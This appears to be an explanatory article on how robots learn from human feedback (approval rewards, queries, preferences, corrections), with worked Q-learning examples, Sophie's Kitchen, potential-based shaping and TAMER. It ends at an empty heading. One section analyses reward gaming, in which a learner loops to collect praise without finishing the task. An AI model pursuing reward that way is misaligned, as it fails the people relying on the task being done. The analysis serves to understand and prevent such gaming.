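# Teaching robots through human feedback: rewards, requests for actions, choices, preferences and corrections

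## What a person can tell a robot while it learns

In interactive robot learning, a person guides a robot while it is still learning its task. This person, called the teacher, may be an engineer or someone who has never programmed. The teacher can approve or disapprove of what the robot does, answer its questions, choose between actions it could take, say which of two outcomes is better, or step in and correct a movement. Each of these kinds of message to the robot is called a feedback channel.

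Instead of giving feedback while a robot learns, people can program its behaviour by hand, or record demonstrations in advance and let it learn from those alone. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), who advocate interactive learning, argue in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that the current attention to very large recorded datasets has overshadowed this approach, which they expect to need less data and to follow people's wishes more closely. A robot that copies recorded demonstrations will sooner or later make a small mistake and reach a situation that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, a survey of how learning machines gather their own information, cite a result of Ross and Bagnell that the error grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long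 can bring four times the error. A teacher who responds while the robot acts gives it information about the situations its mistakes lead to.

### The robot's decision problem

All the worked calculations use one example. A household robot finds a mug on the kitchen counter. It can put the mug on the shelf, put it in the dishwasher, or leave it. The household has a rule about mugs that nobody has told the robot. Perhaps every used mug goes in the dishwasher, or this one was only rinsed and belongs on the shelf, or its owner is coming back to finish the tea. The robot can't tell which from a camera image. *Pack It My Way* (2026), a study of robots that pack objects to a person's taste, notes that human feedback lets robots learn objectives that the physical scene alone does not reveal.

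A state is the robot's description of its situation at one moment, such as where the mug stands, whether it looks empty, and who is in the room. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, which may involve chance. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write a policy as π(s, a), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete trip to the dishwasher.

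The task reward is a numerical score that the robot's software computes from the task itself, without the teacher. Let it be 1 when the robot has cleared the counter and 0 otherwise. Because actions have later consequences, the robot aims at the discounted return, the sum of all coming rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on.

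The robot does not start with correct Q-values. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), improves them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The expression max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket measures how far the old estimate fell short of what the robot just experienced, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap one step closes.

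Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The robot, standing at the counter, puts the mug in the dishwasher. The reward is 1 and the run ends, so the term for the next state is 0 and the Q-value of "dishwasher" rises to 0.5. A second run raises it to 0.75. Credit then travels backwards along a trajectory. When the robot first starts a run in the hall, driving to the counter earns no reward, but its Q-value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34, because it leads to a state with a good action.

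Putting the mug on the shelf clears the counter as well as putting it in the dishwasher. With practice, the Q-values of both actions approach 1, while the Q-value of leaving the mug stays at 0. More practice won't teach the robot to distinguish between the shelf and the dishwasher, or that it should sometimes leave the mug alone, because the task reward carries no information about either.

### Uncertainty, evidence and choice

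A robot can represent what it has yet to learn about the household as a probability distribution over hypotheses: a list of possible rules, each with a probability, all adding up to 1. Take three hypotheses about this mug and give "dishwasher" a probability of 0.5, "shelf" 0.25 and "leave" 0.25. (These figures, like the others in the example, are invented.) When a message m arrives from the teacher, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h:

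P(h | m) = P(m | h) P(h) / P(m)

P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the message, and P(m | h) is the probability that the teacher would send message m if h were true. P(m) is the sum of P(m | h) P(h) over all hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty. It is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses, and is expressed in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy is 0 when one hypothesis has all the probability and about 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. The starting distribution for the mug has 1.5 bits.

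Suppose the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher and the teacher presses a button that means "wrong". People press buttons by mistake and also miss errors, so let the chance of this press be 0.1 if the dishwasher was right and 0.8 if it was not. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of "dishwasher" to 0.11 and raises the other two to 0.44 each. The entropy falls only from 1.5 to 1.39 bits, because the press is evidence against the dishwasher but does not distinguish between the other two actions. Now suppose that, instead of pressing the button, the teacher names an action, giving the right one with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. If the teacher says "shelf", the probability of "shelf" rises to 0.857 and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

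Chernova and Veloso (2014) also say, in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, which first appeared in 2009, that a correction supplying the right action is more informative than a punishment. The calculation shows that this advantage depends on the teacher reliably naming the right action. A teacher who picked one of the three actions at random would leave the distribution unchanged.

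That raises the matter of how to model human error. A common answer is the softmax choice rule, under which people choose better options more often and make most of their mistakes when the options are close in value. For two options A and B, to which the teacher attaches the values R_A and R_B,

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the dishwasher is worth 2 to the teacher and the shelf 1, the rule predicts the choice "dishwasher" 73 percent of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95 percent, and equal values give 50. With more than two options, each one's probability is exp of its own value divided by the sum of exp over all the values. Najar and Chetouani give this form as a way for the robot to choose among its own actions, with Q-values in place of the teacher's values, so the same formula can describe either party.

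The rule depends on the scale of the values. Multiplying all the values by ten leaves the options in the same order, but a teacher who was right 73 percent of the time would now almost never err. Users of the rule have to choose the scale or estimate it from the teacher's answers. If they set it too high, the robot treats a teacher's slip as a strong preference.

### The six types in the 2014 survey

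Lopes and Montesano list six ways earlier researchers had included a teacher in the learning process. The first is extra reinforcement signals. For example, after the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher, the teacher presses a button worth +1 or −1. This human reward, which many papers call "reinforcement", is added to any task reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, describe the idea as letting a human trainer control the reward signal, and set out to examine whether such a signal is compatible with ordinary reward.

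In an action request, the robot asks the teacher a question, or query, such as "What should I do with this mug?" The teacher replies with an action for the robot to take in that state. One work the survey cites here, Grollman and Jenkins (2007), fits the label loosely. They taught a Sony Aibo robot dog behaviours such as ball seeking with a system called Dogged Learning. As Chernova and Veloso describe it, the robot indicates how certain it is, and the teacher then chooses whether to demonstrate more.

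Disambiguation among actions is a narrower query, in which the robot asks which of several actions is right, as in "Shelf or dishwasher?" The survey's example is Chernova and Veloso's system, in which the robot pauses and requests help when a state is unfamiliar or ambiguous. A state is unfamiliar if it lies far from anything the teacher has demonstrated, and ambiguous if the teacher chose different actions in similar earlier states. Only ambiguous states call for disambiguation in the ordinary sense. Even then, the robot asks for a demonstration of the right action instead of listing the candidates, so the survey's label describes the reason for the question more than its wording.

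When a person expresses a preference among states, they tell the robot how the world should be but not how to get there. For example, the teacher might look at a kitchen with the mug on the shelf and say that it is tidy. In *Robot Self-Initiative and Personalization by Learning through Repeated Interactions*, Mason and Lopes (2011) built a robot that takes spoken instructions and gradually begins to act without being told. According to the survey, their cleaning robot stored the arrangement of objects each time the user called the room tidy, and generalised from these to new arrangements.

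The fifth entry is alternating between practice and feedback sessions. The robot tidies alone for a while, then stops, and the teacher reviews a recording of what it did. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010), the learner was a program that controlled units in a strategy game. The teacher can scroll back and forth along the recorded trajectory and mark any available action as good or bad, including actions the learner did not take. With a mug robot, the teacher could scroll to the moment it reached the counter and mark "dishwasher" as bad and "shelf" as good.

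The sixth and last type is choosing actions that maximise the user's feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the learner predicts how much approval each action would earn and takes the action with the highest prediction. The teacher presses the same button after the same action as in the first type, human reward, and only the learner's use of the press differs. The two types should therefore count as one feedback channel.

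The fifth type is not purely a kind of message either, since it also specifies when people communicate. The list mixes what people communicate, when they do so and what the robot does with it. Later surveys sort more strictly by message. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022), for example, distinguishes demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and comparisons. The six-entry list also has no separate entry for corrections and takeovers, although *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) notes a substantial body of work in which robots learn from them.

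### Three questions that separate the types

The types of feedback listed above are better classified by three questions than by their labels: who starts the exchange, what the message refers to, and what the robot updates when it receives the message. The table gives the usual answers for the systems just described.

| Type in the survey | Who starts | What the message refers to | What the robot updates |
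|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reinforcement signals | Teacher | A past action | Reward, and through it the Q-values |
| Action requests | Robot | The next action | Policy |
| Disambiguation among actions | Robot | The next action, out of a few candidates | Policy |
| Preferences among states | Teacher | A state | Model of what the teacher likes |
| Practice and feedback sessions | The timetable | Actions along a recorded trajectory | Policy |
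| Maximising the user's feedback | Teacher | A past action | Model of the teacher's approval |

If the robot starts the exchange, the teacher can do something else between queries, but each query interrupts them, and Lopes and Montesano count the tiredness that many queries cause as a drawback. If the teacher starts it, they have to watch the robot, and the robot can't easily tell what their silence means. Knox and Stone's learner makes no update when it receives no signal, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have been satisfied with the result and stopped training. After a query, silence only means that the teacher hasn't answered yet.

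What a teacher's message refers to is often unclear. Najar and Chetouani separate guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback in a narrow sense, which concerns past ones. A teacher who calls out "dishwasher!" while the robot is reaching for the shelf could be giving either. The problem is worse when the robot acts quickly. In Knox and Stone's experience, people can label each action when several seconds separate them, but not when there are several actions per second. The robot then has to decide which of its recent actions a button press was about, a problem called credit assignment. Answers to the robot's queries can also be matched to the wrong state. Chernova and Veloso's robot keeps sensing its surroundings while it waits, and attaches the answer to the most recent state, since the teacher is most likely looking at that one.

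What the robot learns from a message also depends on what it updates. Suppose the teacher says "good" when the robot puts the mug in the dishwasher. If the software adds that approval to the reward, Q-learning passes part of the credit back to earlier steps, so driving in from the hall gains value too, as in the calculation above. If the software changes the policy directly, the robot becomes more likely to choose the dishwasher in that state, but the drive from the hall is unaffected. The robot can also keep a model that predicts what the teacher would approve of, and use it after the teacher has left the room.

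A robot can also use the answers to action requests in more than one way. It usually stores the answer as an example for the policy, but Lopes and Montesano also describe a method that infers which rewards would explain the teacher's actions. The robot then asks what to do in the state where the best action varies most across the candidate rewards. For the mug, "put it on the shelf" would be evidence of what the household values, which the robot could apply to a bowl or a glass, provided its candidate rewards cover them.

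## Adding a person's approval to the robot's reward

The simplest way to use a teacher's approval is to add it to the task reward and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. With the task reward alone, the mug robot's Q-values for the dishwasher and the shelf both approached 1. If the teacher presses +1 for the dishwasher and −1 for the shelf, the Q-values approach 2 and 0.

The method works as intended if people's button presses act like a reward function, which means people respond to what the robot has just done and always respond to the same behaviour in the same way. Thomaz and colleagues doubted that untrained teachers do this, and built a computer game to find out.

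### A simulated robot that learns to bake

In the game, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. The robot stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and works with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

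*Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists one sequence of 28 actions that ends in a cake. The task reward is −0.04 in every state before the goal, to encourage short sequences, and −1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven, which also ends the trial. Sophie's discount factor is 0.75, so a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be worth only about 0.0004 at the first of those 28 steps. A reward that far away gives a beginner almost no direction, but the teacher's signals can provide some along the way.

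Learning runs in a loop:

1. The software picks an action at random from those with the highest Q-values, or close to the highest.
2. An animation shows Sophie carrying it out, which gives the player a moment to respond.
3. The player can drag the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, anywhere from −1 to 1.
4. The software updates the Q-value of the action just taken, with a learning rate of 0.3, and starts again.

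The game does not wait for the player. If two rewards arrive in one cycle, only the later one counts.

Eighteen people played. They could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, but the software only recorded the click and learned from the reward as if it applied to the whole state. The instructions called all these messages feedback. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake-baking it could then do alone. All but one succeeded in teaching the task.

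### Rewards for actions that have not happened yet

Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. This makes sense only as advice to pick the object up next, because leaving it there empty brought Sophie no closer to baking a cake. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used, and many said in interviews that they had meant to point out what to use next.

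Q-learning has no way to represent such advice. Suppose that all Q-values are 0 and Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf. The player wants it to take the bowl and gives the bowl a reward of +1. Leaving out the small step penalty, the update is

Q(table, turn to shelf) ← 0 + 0.3 [1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0] = 0.3

Turning to the shelf has gained 0.3, and picking up the bowl is still at 0. With all five objects on the shelf and nothing in its hands, Sophie can pick up any object or turn either way, so its chance of taking the bowl remains one in seven. The mistake does little harm here, because turning to the shelf was a reasonable move. If Sophie had just put the flour back when the player wanted it in the bowl, the same +1 would have taught Sophie to put the flour away.

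Many players stopped using object rewards as the session went on, and said these rewards did not seem to work. They were right, since clicking on an object did not affect what Sophie learned.

Players also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8 percent of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a learner needs encouragement, as some players said. They may also give up on negative rewards because Sophie does not visibly react to them.

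The number of rewards per action, which averaged 0.77, rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire of giving rewards. Q-learning's gains often show only when a new trial begins, so Sophie seemed to improve in jumps. Once players noticed this, they concluded that their rewards were helping and gave more of them. But early rewards help the algorithm more than late ones. The increase also meant that the same action could receive no reward early in the session and +1 half an hour later.

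The study was small and used a single simulated task. Its players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, higher than the researchers expected of the public. A software error also interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people. The evidence that players used rewards as guidance is still hard to dismiss, because they rewarded future actions even though the written instructions described rewards as feedback.

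### A separate signal for the next action

Thomaz and colleagues then changed the game so that players could send advice and rewards separately. A player could right-click on an object to mark it with a yellow square, and Sophie chose its next action from those involving that object. In the example above, a click on the bowl leaves only one of the seven actions. The click changes what Sophie tries, while the rewards still change the Q-values. Eleven people played with this guidance signal and 17 without it.

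| Mean per player | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 816 | 368 |
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 |

The guided players needed about half as many trials and less than half as many actions. Failures fell by only about 38 percent, so they made up a larger share of the trials, 81 percent with guidance compared with 66 percent without. The guidance therefore shortened training but did not make each attempt less likely to fail. Guided players had about three trials each that did not end in failure, while unguided players had nearly ten. If players again decided when to stop, some of the reduction in training may have come from guided players who felt in control and finished sooner.

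A test with an expert trainer makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. The expert trained 20 Sophies, some with guidance and some without, and followed a strict best-case routine in both conditions. Guidance helped here too. Thomaz treats the expert's results as a theoretical best case and the players' results as the realistic case. For both comparisons she used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction and reach statistical significance more easily than two-tailed tests.

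Guidance takes effort, and a teacher can't know when the robot needs it unless the robot gives some sign. Thomaz had Sophie look at the objects it might use before it acted. Players who saw this gaze gave less guidance than players who didn't when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when it had many. Thomaz also made Sophie respond to a negative reward by undoing its last action when possible, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. This let teachers see a reaction to their criticism, which they couldn't before, and the thesis reports that it significantly improved learning.

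*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extended Knox and Stone's learner to accept feedback on actions the robot intends to take as well as those it has taken, and applied it to Nexi, a wheeled humanoid robot. A teacher can then disapprove of a dangerous action before it happens, so the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having one first.

### Praise that pays for going in circles

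A separate guidance signal does not remove the bias towards praise, which causes a different problem. Imagine that a player gives Sophie +1 whenever it picks up the flour and nothing when it puts the flour back. Sophie can pick it up, put it back and pick it up again for ever, earning a reward on every second step. The return from this loop is

1 + 0.75² + 0.75⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.5625) ≈ 2.29

Suppose Sophie could instead finish the task in two steps, each earning +1. The trial then ends and the rewards stop, so the return is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. A learner that maximises its return will choose the loop.

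The step penalty of −0.04 is too small to prevent this. It lowers the value of the loop to 2.13 and the value of finishing to 1.71. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.18 per step to make finishing the better choice. A task reward of 1 for finishing would be enough in this case, because it raises the return from finishing to 2.5. But if the player praises every step, an endless loop is worth 4, and the reward for finishing would have to exceed 3.

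The players gave 0.77 rewards per action, and 69.8 percent of those were positive. That is about one positive reward for every two actions, close to the rate assumed in the first calculation. Even so, 17 of the 18 players got their cake. The calculation exaggerates the danger in some respects. Many rewards may have been smaller than 1, players gave a negative reward for roughly one action in four, and a person who sees a robot moving flour back and forth will probably stop praising it.

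Engineers who write extra rewards by hand face the same problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that has to ride a bicycle to a distant point and gets an extra reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the learner may ride in circles, collecting the balancing reward without ever arriving. A robot footballer with an extra reward for reaching the ball has a similar incentive to keep touching it instead of scoring.

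### When an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way of adding rewards that rules out such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. If the potential is 0 while the flour is on the shelf and 1 while Sophie holds it, then with γ = 0.75, picking up the flour earns 0.75 × 1 − 0 = 0.75. Putting it back earns 0.75 × 0 − 1 = −1. The second reward comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.75. The two rewards cancel, so Sophie gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

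The same cancellation occurs along every trajectory. Whatever the robot gains on entering a state, it loses, after discounting, on leaving it. Over a run that starts in s₀ and ends in a state with potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the policy that was best under the task reward is still the best.

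The extra reward can still speed up learning, because Sophie gets 0.75 for picking up the flour long before it has baked anything. For Q-learning, adding this reward has the same effect as starting the Q-values at Φ(s) instead of 0, so the potential is an initial guess that the robot can correct through experience. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the task. They trace some well-known errors in reward design to such additions.

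Raw button presses do not meet the condition. To cancel the praise for picking up the flour, the player would have to give Sophie a matching penalty for putting it back. Players in the kitchen study gave far more praise than criticism, and silence counts as 0. The condition also requires the same extra reward whenever the robot makes the same move between two states, but players gave more rewards as the session went on. They also rewarded moves that Sophie had not yet made.

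A teacher may have good reason to be inconsistent in this way. The robot deserves praise the first time it gets the flour into the bowl, but not the hundredth. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a signal that depends on the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do. The survey classifies four well-known methods for learning from a person's feedback, including Knox and Stone's, none of which adds the feedback to a task reward.

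Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, which is a drawback when the teacher wants to change that policy. If the teacher's wishes about the mug entered only through a potential, the shelf and the dishwasher would remain equally good places to put it, and the robot would never learn the household rule. The method suits a teacher who wants the robot to reach a correctly specified goal sooner. Changing the goal itself means giving up the guarantee and finding another way to notice when the rewards encourage the wrong behavior.

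Most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have also used simpler additions to the reward that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid that learns to run. An engineer can test such a reward over many runs and adjust it, but a person at home with one robot has much less chance to.

### Human reward in recent robot systems

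Some recent systems still add the two rewards together. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replace the button with electrodes on the scalp. When people see a mistake, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way, and a neural network can estimate from the recording the probability p that the person saw an error. The robot's reward is

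r + α(0.5 − p)

where r is a task reward for success and collisions and α is a weight, unrelated to the learning rate. An estimate of 0.5 adds nothing. With α = 0.3, an estimate of 0.8 takes 0.09 off the reward for that step. The weight is the main change from Sophie's Kitchen, where a player's +1 entered at full strength.

The learner was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to carry an object past obstacles. Kim and colleagues trained it with several weights.

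| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the highest success rate. At 0.5, the arm collided least but succeeded less often than with no human signal at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong, noisy signal made the arm too cautious. Another possible explanation is that the formula lets an arm that seems to make no errors earn up to α/2 on every step, whether or not it gets closer to the goal, so a high weight can reward it just for avoiding errors.

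These results are weak evidence about teaching. The standard deviations of the success rates, 0.38 without the signal and 0.45 at the best weight, are two and a half to three times the difference between the rates. Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights reduce collisions, but there were more collisions at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than without the signal. Most importantly, nobody watched the simulated arm. The signals came from a public set of recordings of twelve people observing robot actions in an earlier experiment, and the paper does not explain how a recording made during one action was used to score a different one. An earlier simulation study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), reports that training with brain signals worked significantly better than training with a sparse task reward and about as well as training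 with a dense one, which scores the robot throughout the task.

On real robots, a person's reward sometimes replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. *USER* (2026), a system for training robots in the physical world, uses a human reward for tasks such as tightening a cap. The reward is sparse, meaning the person judges the result rather than each movement. If the run ends with that judgement, the robot can't collect extra reward by going in circles. But a sparse reward gives the robot little direction along the way, and in these tasks it also learned from 20 or 40 demonstrations. For peg insertion, the team trained an image classifier on 20 successful runs to recognise success. The classifier worked about as well as human labels, so a person doesn't have to watch every attempt.

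Another option is to train the teacher. The interface in *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) displays the robot's state and action, the reward the participant gives, and the ideal reward. Participants then work through exercises in which one factor varies and the others stay fixed. In the practice task, the robot has to reach a target, and the ideal reward depends on its distance from the target and the size of its movement, but not on the direction. Moving the right way leads to states with higher rewards, and the learning algorithm includes those later rewards in the action's value, so people don't need to reward direction separately, though most would want to. Such training requires a task whose ideal reward somebody already knows, so it can teach people how rewards work but can't give them the right reward for a household's rule about mugs.

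### Signs of trouble in the training log

Sophie's software stored the time of every action, state change and reward, along with any object the player had clicked on. Such a record is enough to detect the main failures if it stores the human reward and the task reward separately, because their sum can rise steadily while the robot accomplishes nothing.

A robot stuck in a loop keeps returning to the same few states and accumulating human reward, but completes no more tasks than before. A stalled robot makes few errors but also completes few tasks, like the simulated arm at the highest weight. Lowering the weight of the human reward for a few runs is an easy test for both problems. If the robot starts finishing the task again, the approval was probably outweighing the reward for completing it.

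A reward is probably meant for a future action if it comes when the robot has just turned towards something but has not touched it, or if it concerns an object the robot has yet to use. If such rewards are common, the teacher needs a separate way to give advice, as Sophie's players did, because more rewards of the same kind would only add to the confusion.

Researchers seldom check for this. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people. The most common measure of the feedback was how much of it the robot received. Only one study evaluated its timing, and only two evaluated whether it was correct. The paper also reports a virtual reality experiment in which people judged how a robot moved around them. Feedback that participants volunteered was a better reflection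 of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. This is a reason to let the teacher press a reward button at any time, even though the robot then has to work out what each press refers to.

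## Predicting approval and choosing the action expected to earn it

When software adds a teacher's approval to the task reward, the robot tries to collect as much approval as it can over time. Knox and Stone's learner, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), instead uses approval as a label for what the robot has just done. It has no task reward and uses the teacher's button presses to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the human reward for taking action a in state s.

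### The learning loop

The software repeats four operations at every time step:

1. It adds up the presses since the previous step to get the human reward h. Two quick presses count as stronger approval or disapproval than one.
2. If h is not 0, it moves its prediction for the last action towards h.
3. It reads the new state and predicts the human reward for each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

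If the software stores a separate prediction for every state and action, the second operation is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning update with γ set to 0 and the human reward in place of the task reward. Knox and Stone published instructions for programmers to make these changes to Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, and they suggest a learning rate of 0.01 or less. The mug example uses a rate of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short.

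All three predictions start at 0. The robot happens to choose the dishwasher, the teacher presses −1, and the prediction for the dishwasher falls to −0.5. When the next mug appears, the predictions for the shelf and for leaving the mug alone are both still 0. The robot picks the shelf, the teacher presses +1, and the prediction for the shelf rises to 0.5. From then on the robot puts every such mug on the shelf.

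Most reinforcement learners take some actions at random to discover better ones. TAMER can usually do without this, because criticism lowers the predicted approval for an action until another action has the highest prediction. But the robot in the example never tried leaving the mug. If its owner was coming back to finish the tea, and the teacher praised putting the mug on the shelf only because the counter looked tidy, the robot would keep putting it there until somebody objected. Knox and Stone accept that random exploration is necessary when the teacher does not know about an action or its value. They advised their teachers to criticise more and praise less until the desired action appeared, and then to reward it heavily.

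Real tasks have too many states to make a separate prediction for each one. The 2009 version of TAMER describes each state and action with a list of numbers, called features, and predicts approval as a weighted sum of them. Feedback changes the weights, so praise for how the robot handles one mug also affects how it handles a similar one.

### Why the robot ignores later approval

Q-learning gave no value to the drive from the hall until the robot had learned what it could do at the counter. A teacher already knows where the drive leads and can praise it the first time. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the first paper on the method, assumes that people consider an action's long-term effects when they press the button. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of checkers, where a teacher may criticise a move that will lead to a bad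 position later, even though it loses no pieces immediately.

On this view, a press is closer to a Q-value than to a reward, so a robot that added up future presses would count the same consequences more than once. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every sensible step. With γ = 0.9, a direct route of two steps would be worth 1.9 and a detour of five steps about 4.1, so the robot would prefer the detour. With γ = 0, each step is worth 1, and future praise gives the robot no reason to take a detour or enter the endless loops described for Sophie.

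In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) report that, in their research on discounting, they found it much easier to design algorithms for human reward when the learner is short-sighted. They examined the other projects they knew of that used human reward and found that all of them discounted the future heavily, though less than TAMER. Sophie's Kitchen, for example, used a discount factor of 0.75.

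With TAMER, the teacher has to comment on the steps as well as the result. If the teacher praises only the mug's arrival on the shelf, TAMER's prediction for driving in from the hall stays at 0, and the robot has no reason to make the trip. A far-sighted learner would spare the teacher this work if it could avoid the loops. The only successful far-sighted method for human reward that Knox and colleagues knew of was their own, which they planned to demonstrate on a simple grid.

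### Which action a late press refers to

In Tetris, Knox and Stone counted the placement of a whole piece as one action, so the teacher had time to respond before the next one. In Mountain Car, another of their test tasks, a simulated car took an action about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more by the time the teacher's feedback arrived.

TAMER divides the credit for such a press among the recent steps. Each step receives the probability that it was the one the teacher meant, calculated from an assumed distribution of response delays. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. That interval is 0.4 seconds long, so each second of overlap with it is worth 1/0.4 = 2.5 units of credit. If the press comes just as a step ends, the division is:

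| When the step took place | Overlap with the interval | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s before the press | 0 s | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The software multiplies its prediction for each step by the step's credit, adds the results, and subtracts this sum from the human reward. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to the step's credit. Suppose all four predictions are 0, the steps share no features and the learning rate is 0.2. If the teacher presses +1, the predictions rise by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075.

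If the teacher meant a single action, at least 62.5 percent of the credit went to other actions. This error often averages out over many presses, because the action the teacher likes keeps appearing in the interval while the actions around it vary. It does not average out if the car always makes the same unnecessary movement just before the good one. Repetition also doesn't help a teacher who takes a full second to respond, because the credit then goes to steps 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the intended one.

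The right interval depends on what people wait for before giving feedback. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) found that people training a learner to play a bowling video game tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Knox and Stone had earlier suggested a gamma distribution of delays that peaks at about 0.3 seconds, which would give less than 1 percent of the credit to steps more than 2 seconds old. A uniform distribution reaching back 4 seconds gives those steps more than half the credit, and learners that used it scored higher. The comparison was small, with nine teachers for one distribution and eight for the other.

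### Fast progress and an early plateau

Nine people trained Tetris-playing agents for Knox and Stone. They watched the game and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. They knew nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of them could not program. The table compares the agents' results with those of published algorithms that learned from the game's score, without a teacher.

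| Method | Mean lines cleared in game 3 | Best mean | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods search among whole policies and keep those that score well. They learned nothing for at least the first 100 games and then became thousands of times better than anything the teachers produced.

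TAMER's result took more than three games of effort, because the teachers had practised on two earlier runs. The software also knew how each placement would change the board and predicted approval from that change. A household robot often can't predict the effect of an action so exactly. Even so, Knox and Stone's own Sarsa player cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

In Mountain Car, the car sits in a valley between two hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Nineteen people trained cars for three runs of 20 attempts, the first run being practice. On average, their cars did better than a Sarsa learner tuned to do well within three attempts. They also beat a Sarsa learner tuned for 20 attempts during the first five attempts, and performed about equally after that. The five best trainers' cars beat both Sarsa learners throughout,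 while the five worst trainers' cars ended up somewhat behind the learner tuned for 20 attempts. The four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

Learning from a teacher's approval therefore produces a decent policy quickly, but not necessarily the best one. Thousands of failed attempts are rarely practical on a robot, so a quick start matters more for a robot than for a Tetris program.

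### From a few features to camera images

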